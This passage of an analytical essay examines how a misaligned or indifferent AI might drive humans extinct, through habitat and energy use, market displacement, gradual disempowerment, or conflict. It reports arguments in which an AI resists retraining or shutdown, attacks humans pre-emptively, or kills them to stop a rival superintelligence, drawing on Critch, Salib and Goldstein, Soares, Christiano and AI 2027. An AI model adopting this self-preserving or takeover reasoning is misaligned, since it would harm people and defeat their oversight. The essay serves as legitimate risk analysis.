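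For land, Soares is right to within a factor of two. He may be closer if he is comparing amounts of electricity, which would raise the land figure to about 11 days, because a power station can turn about 40 per cent of a fuel's energy into electricity, while solar panels convert about 20 per cent of sunlight. Many forests hold more living matter than average and would exceed ten days on either measure.

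Even so, burning the biosphere would yield only as much energy as a few days of sunlight, and the AI could do it only once. The whole biosphere holds about 19,000 exajoules, which would run the present world economy for 30 years but an industry 600 times larger for only 18 days. The fuel matters most to a small industry, which is also the kind that people have the best chance of stopping. Soares argues that burning it could still be worthwhile because even a slight speed-up might let an AI's space probes reach more distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts those galaxies out of reach, but Christiano calls the gain a "rounding error".

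Bar-On and colleagues estimate that human bodies contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon in total, enough to power today's economy for a little over a day. An AI looking for fuel would have almost no reason to use people in particular, although Yudkowsky's line about atoms also covers other uses.

If an AI burned the biosphere, people would die regardless of how much the AI gained, because all their food would burn too. The fire would also release about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to about 49 years of present emissions. Schramski and colleagues estimate that the carbon in living things has already fallen by about 45 per cent in the past 2,000 years, mainly because people cleared forests and other vegetation. They write that nobody knows how much living matter humans need to survive.

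### What data centres use now

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the world's data centres, which run ordinary internet services as well as AI, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17 per cent in a year. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50 per cent. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 TWh by 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

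Data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). Their share of all energy use is much smaller, because electricity is only part of it.

The 485 TWh that data centres used over the year averages out to 55 gigawatts, or about 0.0001 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Their power use would have to grow about 220,000-fold to reach the 12,000 TW in the waste-heat calculation. That would take 78 years at 17 per cent a year.

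Their demands on land and water are also tiny on a world scale. Powering every data centre with the same solar panels as before would take about 1,400 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Greater London. Removing all their heat by evaporating fresh water would use about 0.7 cubic kilometres a year, less than a five-thousandth of the fresh water people withdraw. That excludes the water used by the power stations that supply them. In some places, though, a few large data centres can use a noticeable share of the local supply.

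AI's total energy use has grown despite better efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but people are using AI more often and for more demanding work, such as making videos. The agency also estimates that the economic growth AI brings could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent by 2035. These amounts are far below what would threaten human survival.

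Today's data centres also depend on people at every step. The IEA lists shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections, along with local opposition to proposed sites. Construction relies on outside investors, who could change their minds.

The habitat-destruction scenario assumes an industry that doesn't depend on human workers. Machines would have to mine and refine ore, make chips, build power stations and repair one another. Otherwise the industry would stop when its workforce died, and probably well before. Vermeer's list of what an AI would need also includes the ability to keep operating without humans, since the killing would have to continue after society began to collapse.

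Automated industry would also have to grow very fast to produce the shorter times in these calculations. To double in a year, the existing mines and factories would have to build a second set of equal size, along with the power supply to run it. According to the Energy Institute's figures, the world economy grew 14-fold in 75 years, doubling about every 20 years. If machines could build more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer slow growth, but opening mines, moving materials and waiting for concrete to set would still take time.

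## Displacement through markets and competition

Humans could lose the land and energy they need without any single AI planning to take them. Many companies might each buy or use what their automated businesses need, and together leave too little for people. This version of the argument is the most like habitat destruction, because nobody has to intend the result or be powerful enough to cause it alone, just as no single builder in San Francisco wiped out the Xerces blue butterfly.

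A market gives people some protection that the butterfly lacked. A company that doesn't care about human survival still has to pay for the farmland it wants, so people can keep the land as long as they can outbid the company. Their safety depends on how much money they have and where it comes from.

### Critch's automated companies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a detailed story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers run companies but turns out to do most of a manager's job. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they negotiate faster. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities form what Critch calls a "production web", which needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, robots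 and software replace nearly all its workers, who receive generous payoffs.

At first the companies are hard to stop because they provide plentiful cheap goods, and competition law is designed to prevent harm to consumers, who are doing well. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and their facilities are well defended. The companies then gradually use up or destroy resources "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

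Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax theirs. All three end the same way, because competition to produce more drives the process whichever company takes each step. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, since a competitor would take its place. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and making the competition less intense.

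Companies must buy farmland from its owners, but nobody owns the air. Oxygen would be very hard to use up, so waste heat and greenhouse gases are better examples of how companies could damage it. Suppose a factory earns its owner $10 million and does $50 million of damage, spread evenly over 1,000 companies, including the owner. The owner bears only $50,000 of the damage, so it builds the factory. If every company does the same, each gains $10 million and loses $50 million. Companies whose machines tolerate heat would lose less and have even less reason to stop.

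It is also unclear how much of the harm in Critch's story comes from competition. The companies are already misaligned, because their real objectives emerged from early training and are opaque. An automated company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could trade just as fast and would have no reason to starve them, though it might neglect everybody else. Competition may contribute to the extinction mainly by preventing people from correcting the AI systems in time.

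### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI did what its users asked. The paper uses "disempowerment" to mean that humans can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. They think this is partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of the economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content.

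If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to look after them. Those that keep people in their jobs lose out to those that replace them with AI. The closest existing example is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil money or other outside income. It depends less on its citizens' taxes, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government with automated police and soldiers would not even need that loyalty, and its forces would not refuse orders. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, as when companies use their growing profits to lobby governments and sway public opinion.

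Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities, even though entertainment might be cheap and plentiful. Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival directly. It can happen because automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop making what people need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live, although nobody intended it.

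In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, and their reactions have often changed the course of earlier technologies.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and argue that they might not, because the pressures in different areas reinforce each other. People might try to use the government to protect their economic power, but companies replacing workers with AI would be using their growing wealth to win over the same government and the public. Kulveit and colleagues add that if only some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence. In one version of Critch's story, people appeal to their governments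 to shut the companies down, but the governments cannot do it without a civil war. Jedlička is right that these reasons why resistance might fail need more support. But Jedlička also expects that the reaction to AI could bring major social conflict, which would make the future harder to predict but not necessarily safer.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a simpler objection, that people have strong selfish reasons not to lose control completely. It accepts that all humans could lose power even if AI systems were aligned, but guesses, without a model, that this is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. A 2024 essay by Critch, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, is far more pessimistic, though its estimate doesn't come from a model either. It gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control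 in a way that leads to extinction, with the last people most likely dying in the 2040s.

### How wages could fall below the cost of food

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain how AIs might outcompete people for land and energy. They draw on Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that scarce resources limit the size of the human population. In their scenario, humans and independent AIs are two populations that use goods to reproduce. Humans need food and housing, while AIs need things like energy, silicon and aluminium. The technology for making more AIs improves quickly, but human biology hardly changes.

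At first the AIs benefit people, because they produce a lot and mostly want materials, such as silicon, that people have little use for. As the AIs multiply, they compete for things nobody can make more of, especially land and energy, and prices rise beyond what most people can pay. The human population could then fall even if nobody starves, because couples who cannot afford the space and education they want for their children may have too few to replace themselves. The scenario assumes that humans do not own the AIs and so do not receive what the AIs earn.

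Matthew Barnett made a related argument about pay in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). A subsistence wage is the least a worker can live on. Barnett uses a standard equation for an economy's output,

Y = A L^a K^b W^c,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human or AI), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is aY/L.

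Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 per cent. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, they fall by only half, and technology that doubled output would offset that fall. Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

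The outlook for food is worse than these wage figures suggest. In the same equation, the rent on a unit of land is cY/W, so one wage can rent (a/c) × (W/L) units of land. Multiplying labour by 1,000 divides that amount by 1,000. General improvements in technology don't help, because they raise wages and rents by the same proportion. A worker could afford plenty of manufactured goods but not the land to grow a meal. Higher crop yields, or food that needs no farmland, would ease the problem by reducing the land each person needs.

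When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce again. AI removes that floor, since wages can keep falling until they reach the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

Wages could also fall without a shortage of land. A comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay comparing workers with horses, describes an economy where investors can buy either equipment for people to use or machines that need nobody. If H is how productive human work is with a given amount of equipment, R is how productive the machines are, and s is labour's share of output in human work, wages are proportional to

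H × (H/R)^((1 − s)/s).

As R rises, investors move their money into machines, and people have less equipment to work with. If s is two-thirds, H grows by 2 per cent a year, and R grows by 10 per cent a year, then wages halve in about 39 years. To keep wages steady, H would have to grow about a third as fast as R.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is more optimistic about pay. In its model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and average pay stays above its pre-AGI level. But output in the model grows in proportion to computing power and labour, with no fixed supply of land to limit it. Much of the disagreement with Barnett is therefore about whether land and energy become scarce.

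### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reply that people will always have useful work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other work than it would for anyone else. This can be true even of someone who is worse at every task. For example:

| | Pages translated in a day | Invoices checked in a day | Invoices given up per page |
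|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Machine | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but the person has a comparative advantage in translation. Suppose checking an invoice earns one cent. A person who checks invoices all day earns 20 cents. If the person translates ten pages instead, the machine can check 100 more invoices, worth $1. The machine's owner would therefore pay up to $1 for the translation, and any price between 20 cents and $1 benefits both sides.

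If food costs $3 a day, the person cannot live on that wage. The theory shows that both sides gain from trading, but not that the gain is enough to live on. It also compares trading with not trading, taking what each side owns as given. Even if the theory is correct, people could still be worse off than before AI, for example because automated companies have driven up the price of the land that grows their food.

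### American horses after the tractor and the car

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers facing automation with horses, which had survived many earlier inventions. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains could not take goods and passengers to the door, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

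The internal combustion engine could eventually replace horses in nearly all their work. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924, according to a passage by the economic historian Gregory Clark in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* (The Geography of Transport Systems). Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

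The fall in the United States was larger. The table combines farm counts from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959) with later estimates from US Equestrian, American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released* and the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*.

| Year | Animals (millions) | Animals counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 | Horses and mules on farms |
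| 1940 | 14.5 | Horses and mules on farms |
| 1950 | 7.8 | Horses and mules on farms |
| 1958 | 3.3 | Horses and mules on farms |
| 2005 | 9.2 | All horses |
| 2017 | 7.2 | All horses |
| 2023 | 6.65 | All horses |

The farm figures show a fall of 87 per cent in 38 years. The later recovery is harder to measure. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) notes that today's official farm census leaves out riding and boarding stables. If the older counts also left them out, the low point was higher than 3.3 million and the recovery smaller than it looks.

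Much of the early decline in farm horses probably came from farmers breeding fewer replacements, since many kept their old animals after buying a tractor. In 1940, the number of horses slaughtered in federally inspected plants was equal to only 6 per cent of that year's fall in the number of horses on farms, though the figure averaged about 40 per cent from 1948 to 1958. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a similarly slow human decline, in which people have fewer children.

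Cheaper feed did not keep horses in work. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time. Cheap AI-made goods might likewise do little for people if one necessity, such as land, remained expensive.

Horses survived being replaced by tractors because people liked them. Breeders registered about 2,000 thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s, mainly for racing. Most American horses are now kept for sport or recreation. An indifferent AI would not be fond of people, so the survival of horses gives little reason to expect that people would survive in the same way. Unlike horses, though, people can own property, buy shares in the companies whose machines replace them, and vote to tax those machines.

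### Property, votes and transfers

People could live well without wages if they had other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, partly because people also earn money from investments. The three run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. People with no investments could rely on government payments or charity.

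Korinek and Stiglitz add that governments could tax the rising income from land and use the revenue to compensate the people who lose out. Such a tax does not discourage production, because the amount of land stays the same whatever its owners pay.

If all land cost the same to rent, people would need only about 1 per cent of the world's income to rent today's cropland, however large the economy became. This is because landowners together receive a tenth of total output in the wage example, where c is 0.1, and crops cover about a tenth of the world's land. If labour and capital grew 1,000-fold, rents would rise about 500-fold, so a fixed sum that once covered the rent on a whole field would cover only about one five-hundredth of it.

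People therefore need either the land itself or a lasting share of the world's income. Korinek and Stiglitz consider both options. The first is to forbid people to sell their land and other scarce resources to AIs, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Without a ban, people might sell because they may be less patient than AIs, and AIs might outbid any human buyer. The second is to pay people an income that rises with the price of those resources.

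Several protections would have to fail before a lack of money threatened human survival. Private wealth stops protecting people if they sell it, if courts no longer enforce their ownership, or if new companies grow so fast that older investments become a tiny share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example illustrates relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since the aristocrats did not go hungry.

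Taxes fail if companies can hide their income or move to countries that don't tax it, and votes fail if elections no longer determine what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on transfers makes the loss of voting power more dangerous. Governments now depend on taxes from people's work, but people living on transfers would depend on the government, which would have less reason to listen to them. Even if people lost their influence over a government, it might keep paying them out of habit, law or sympathy.

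Neither wealth nor transfers would protect people from damage that companies do not pay for. If industry overheated the planet, even the richest person could not buy back a tolerable climate. Preventing that would require limits on total heat and emissions. Governments would have to enforce these limits together, because one country's restraint would achieve little if industry grew elsewhere.

Property, taxes and pollution limits all depend on governments that can make automated companies obey the law, so all three protections could fail at once if a government lost this ability. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they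 will try to get around it.

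## How human resistance and bargaining change the case

Unlike the snails that dams flooded in the Coosa River, humans can foresee a project that threatens them, object to the plans, sabotage the machinery or offer the builders a reason to build elsewhere. An AI that starts out indifferent to people may therefore acquire reasons to fight them or bargain with them.

Let R be the loss an indifferent AI expects if it leaves people able to interfere with it. Let K be the cost of removing them, including the risk of losing, and T what it expects to gain from dealing with them. Leaving aside the land and energy that people use, the AI has a reason to remove them when

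R > K + T.

The engineers had nothing to gain by fighting the snails or bargaining with them, so R and T were both zero. The snails died only because they lived on the river bed. Human resistance gives an AI more reason to remove people, which raises R, but it also makes them harder to remove, which raises K. Trade raises T because the AI gains something by bargaining with people.

### How resistance leads to conflict

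Suppose an AI's industry starts to take over farmland, and people try to stop it by cutting off its power or shutting it down. An AI that can plan will expect this and may act before they do. It could do so without wanting to harm anyone, just as the Tasmanian government could pay bounties for dead thylacines without hating them.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that conflict between humans and AI could begin well before land runs short. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI has goals of its own will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the police and courts will support the company. The AI cannot pursue its goals after a shutdown, so it has a reason to resist.

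Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model the interaction between humans and AI as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently. They assign numbers to each outcome to represent how much each side values it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
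| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

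The result depends on the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose. If a war would leave both sides worse off than surrender, an AI that expected an attack would do better to surrender. They accept that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also limit the argument to AIs of moderate power, because people could switch off a much weaker AI and a much stronger one would have little to fear from people.

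### The threat of a second superintelligence

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people could build a second superintelligence, which could threaten even an AI too strong for people to defeat themselves. The first AI could try to prevent this by monitoring everyone, but the monitoring would have to work even while people tried to evade it, and Soares thinks killing them would be much easier.

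Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from humans using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that these would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. An AI might only need to control advanced chips and large data centres rather than watch everyone, because building a superintelligence requires both, at least with present methods.

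None of this fully answers Soares, because an indifferent AI would compare the resources needed to guard people indefinitely with those needed to kill them once, and choose whichever took less, even if the difference was tiny. Being easy to guard protects people only if the AI has some other reason to keep them alive, such as trade or a slight concern for them. The argument that guarding is easy also assumes that the AI has already won, but an AI still taking power might have no guards to spare.

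### Christiano's ranking of causes

Christiano considers three causes of death more likely than complete indifference, and he ranks war between AIs first. In peacetime, AIs would give up little by sparing people, because developing a few days faster would barely increase the resources that AIs as a whole end up with. In a war, a lead of a few days could give one AI a much larger share of those resources, so an AI that stopped to protect farmland might lose.

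Comparatively weak AIs might also kill many people while taking power, either to carry out threats meant to make humans back down or because they could not otherwise be sure that humans were harmless. The remaining cause is a preference that conflicts with human survival, such as impatience to expand into space or a dislike of people.

Human resistance is central only to the deaths caused by weak AIs taking power. In a war between AIs, people might die much as the snails did, even if they had opposed no one, because an AI under pressure from another AI took what they needed to live. An AI that disliked people might be hostile, and the habitat-destruction model does not cover that case.

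Christiano's ranking is a judgement, and he doesn't give a separate probability for each cause. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage early, which would make long fights over resources unlikely. If Soares is right, the cause that Christiano ranks highest would matter much less.

### Expansion before killing in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional forecast in which an AI expands its industry before it kills anyone. A company trains the AI, which wants, roughly, to continue doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects, so it is very nearly an indifferent AI.

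The story *AI 2027* has two endings. In the one where the race to build better AI continues, a later system spends about three months of 2030 covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, building around the people. It then finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", according to a repost of the story, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gives the motive as making room for more solar panels and data centres.

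That summary is plausible because, in the story, the AI captures political institutions so thoroughly that most people would not resist. The killing is nevertheless deliberate. Even if people were in the way only because of where they live, an indifferent AI might find it easier to kill them than to keep building around them.

A story can make a sequence of events easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that the sequence is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues have also changed their dates more than once. After publication, they moved their forecast for superintelligence later, to 2034. In early 2026 their research group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

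### Why people do not trade with ants

A common reply to the suggestion that AI might trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that people who say this misunderstand why, because they assume that ants have nothing people want, or nothing people couldn't simply take.

Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, checking walls for leaks and keeping other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Grace estimates that a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. People cannot get this work by force, and killing the ants would gain them only some dirt and a few crumbs.

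Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because ants cannot understand an offer and may lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. If ants could understand offers and keep promises, people might put a plate of honey in the garden in return for the ants leaving the house. Humans can do both, so this obstacle would not apply to an AI dealing with people. Even people with no useful skills could offer to move out of the way, which might take fewer of the AI's resources than fighting them.

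Grace concedes that humans are worse placed than ants in another respect, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. She expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while, but doesn't claim that these will last forever.

Being able to communicate may not be enough to protect people from an AI. People communicate with dogs and horses well enough to reward them for work, but they also own them, breed them to suit human purposes and often kill the dangerous ones. Humanity also cannot accept an offer as a single party. If an AI offered people a deal to leave their land, most might go while a few stayed to sabotage its machines. An AI that expected this might not make the offer.

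### Legal rights as a basis for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Companies already have these rights. Their purpose is to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights for their own sake.

An agreement not to attack would not be enough, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it and perhaps nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small agreements. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and it could sue if the other party did not provide the time.

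In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking an unprepared opponent. An attack would end the trade, so both sides do better by continuing.

This calculation gives a deal in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that if later deals counted for less, peace would generally just need more rounds of trade. That is true only if the discount is small. If the value of each deal falls by more than 0.06 per cent from the one before, even an endless series adds up to less than 5,000. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20 per cent a year if there is one deal a day, but only 0.06 per cent a year if there is one deal a year.

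Trust matters too, because mutual attack is still a possible outcome. If the AI expects humans to attack, it does better to attack as well, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Whether it should trade therefore depends on how likely a human attack is and on how much the trade is worth. The payoffs give these limits:

| Total value of trade to the AI | Trade is better if the chance of a human attack is below |
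|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Peace is very fragile when trade is worth only slightly more than war. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous over time, which would make peace much more secure. They also think that granting AIs rights would itself show them that humans intended to cooperate.

A simple right not to be deleted would be less reliable. Humans would give something up and get nothing in return, so an AI might expect them to withdraw the right later. The right also works only for some payoffs. In the original game, humans could give up 1,000 of their 5,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and the remaining 4,000 would still be more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999 to them, the same concession would leave them with 2,999, so they would have no reason to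 make it.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from relations between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This is reasonable support for the general idea, but in none of these cases could one side expect to learn to do everything the other did.

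Giving AIs property would also help them gain power. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, or a broad right to privacy, and suggest that an AI should lose its rights if it uses its wealth to become more dangerous. They add that fines can deter an AI only if it owns something.

### When trade stops protecting people

Soares doubts that trade would protect humans, because they are unlikely to be the best possible trading partners. Once an AI could turn the material in people's bodies into something more useful, such as a machine that works without payment, it would gain more by doing so than by trading with them. Soares adds that an AI might kill people even before it could build such replacements, to stop them from creating a second superintelligence.

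Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if human work lost its value. Humans could sell land and other resources, but once the AI had bought what it wanted, they would have only their labour to offer. Comparative advantage could keep that labour worth buying even if the AI were better at every task. But this works only if people can live without the resource that is scarcest for the AI.

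An AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its buildings, because people don't need chips to live. If it was short of energy, feeding its workers would use up what it lacked. It would then have a strong reason to take over the world's energy supply and let people starve. This is a serious weakness in the case for trade, because the habitat-destruction model describes an AI short of land and energy. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might end the shortage by inventing fusion power. That would help people only if the AI limited its use of that power, since the waste heat could still make the Earth unlivable.

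People with nothing to sell could still bargain if an AI stood to lose enough by fighting them. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side then expects to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 per cent. But the terms get worse for humans as the AI gets stronger. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, it would expect to get about 98 per cent by fighting, so humans could keep at most about 2 per cent in a peaceful split.

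People could not insist on keeping anything if an AI could defeat them without loss. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do that, partly because the losing side can destroy resources the winner wants. They agree that legal rights would make no difference against such an AI. Courts can protect people only while someone can enforce their rulings against the AI, just as wealth protects people from displacement through markets only while the law protects property.

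Competition between AIs would not necessarily strengthen the human position. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects competing AIs to cooperate against humans, and points out that the colonial powers were constantly fighting each other too. But an AI at war with another might want human allies, which would give it a reason to offer them good terms.

### People as obstacles

If an AI killed people to stop them interfering, human extinction would be more like that of the thylacine, which people hunted to protect sheep, than that of the slitshells, river snails that died out when dams destroyed their habitat. The habitat-destruction model would be wrong about the cause of death but right that the process can start without hostility, since the AI would leave people alone if that took fewer resources.

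Mistaking the cause would matter in practice because a deliberate attack could come much earlier than destruction of the habitat. Destroying the habitat would take an industry using tens or hundreds of times as much energy as people use today. An AI that feared being shut down would need only the means to kill people and, unless it was willing to stop running too, enough machines to keep itself going afterwards. People who watched only for runaway industrial growth might therefore miss the danger.

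Giving up the ability to resist would not necessarily make people safer. The AI would have less reason to attack them, but they would also have less to bargain with. If it then had a use for their farmland, they could do little more to stop it than the snails could.

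## What it would cost to spare humans

A very capable AI would probably give up less than a billionth of its eventual resources by keeping humans alive, so it might spare them even if it cared only enough to give up a tiny share. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks AIs would probably care at least that much, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent if misaligned AIs take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think that unless people succeed in making AI care about them, almost every outcome ends with everyone dead. The two sides agree on most of the arithmetic but disagree about what a weak motive to keep humans alive would lead an AI to do.

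### The price of delay

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from saving time, because an AI that kept the Earth livable would have to build more slowly at first. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

A month's delay matters only because distant galaxies keep passing out of reach. Suppose that for each year an AI waits, it loses one in five billion of the galaxies it could have reached. It would then lose about one in 60 billion by waiting a month. On the same assumption, Christiano's range corresponds to delays of two days to five years.

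The cost also depends on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt gives rough figures for three possibilities:

| What the AI preserves | Share of its long-run resources |
|---|---|
| People's minds, as computer simulations of their brains | Perhaps a trillionth |
| People's bodies, in shelters | Well under a billionth |
| The Earth, with an environment people can live in | Probably under a billionth |

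Building shelters and moving everyone into them would probably delay an AI by less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact and building in space instead might take up to three years longer. Being generous to humans later would require almost no sacrifice compared with the delay. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans a whole star, some decades on, would use far less than 10^-20 of the resources in all the galaxies an AI could reach.

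The options that use fewer resources would not save the world people know. An AI could boil the oceans and still keep people alive in shelters. It could also simulate people's brains, but many people would regard the simulation as a copy made after their death. Greenblatt counts such copying as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it after thinking it over.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, to show how small these amounts are. People spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Because sparing humans would take so little, even a tiny preference for or against human survival could decide whether humans survive.

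### Sunlight and Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, attacks the idea that a low cost protects anyone. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and asks what it would lose by leaving a hole for the Earth. A planet of radius R at distance d from the Sun receives this share of its light:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)².

Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, given its radius of 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun of 150 million kilometres. Yudkowsky compares an AI that could spare this light to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not give you $77 just because he can afford it.

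Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the same essay, objected that Arnault does give money away. They put his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times $77. One thought a fairer comparison was a founder who asks to keep drawing the $77 a year his small company earned before Arnault seized it and made it enormously profitable. Arnault would probably agree, because the founder is asking only to keep what he already had.

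Another commenter argued that Arnault turns strangers down because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost more than $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. The reply was that other species and earlier generations of AI might also ask to be spared, and it is hard to say why an indifferent AI would favour humans over them.

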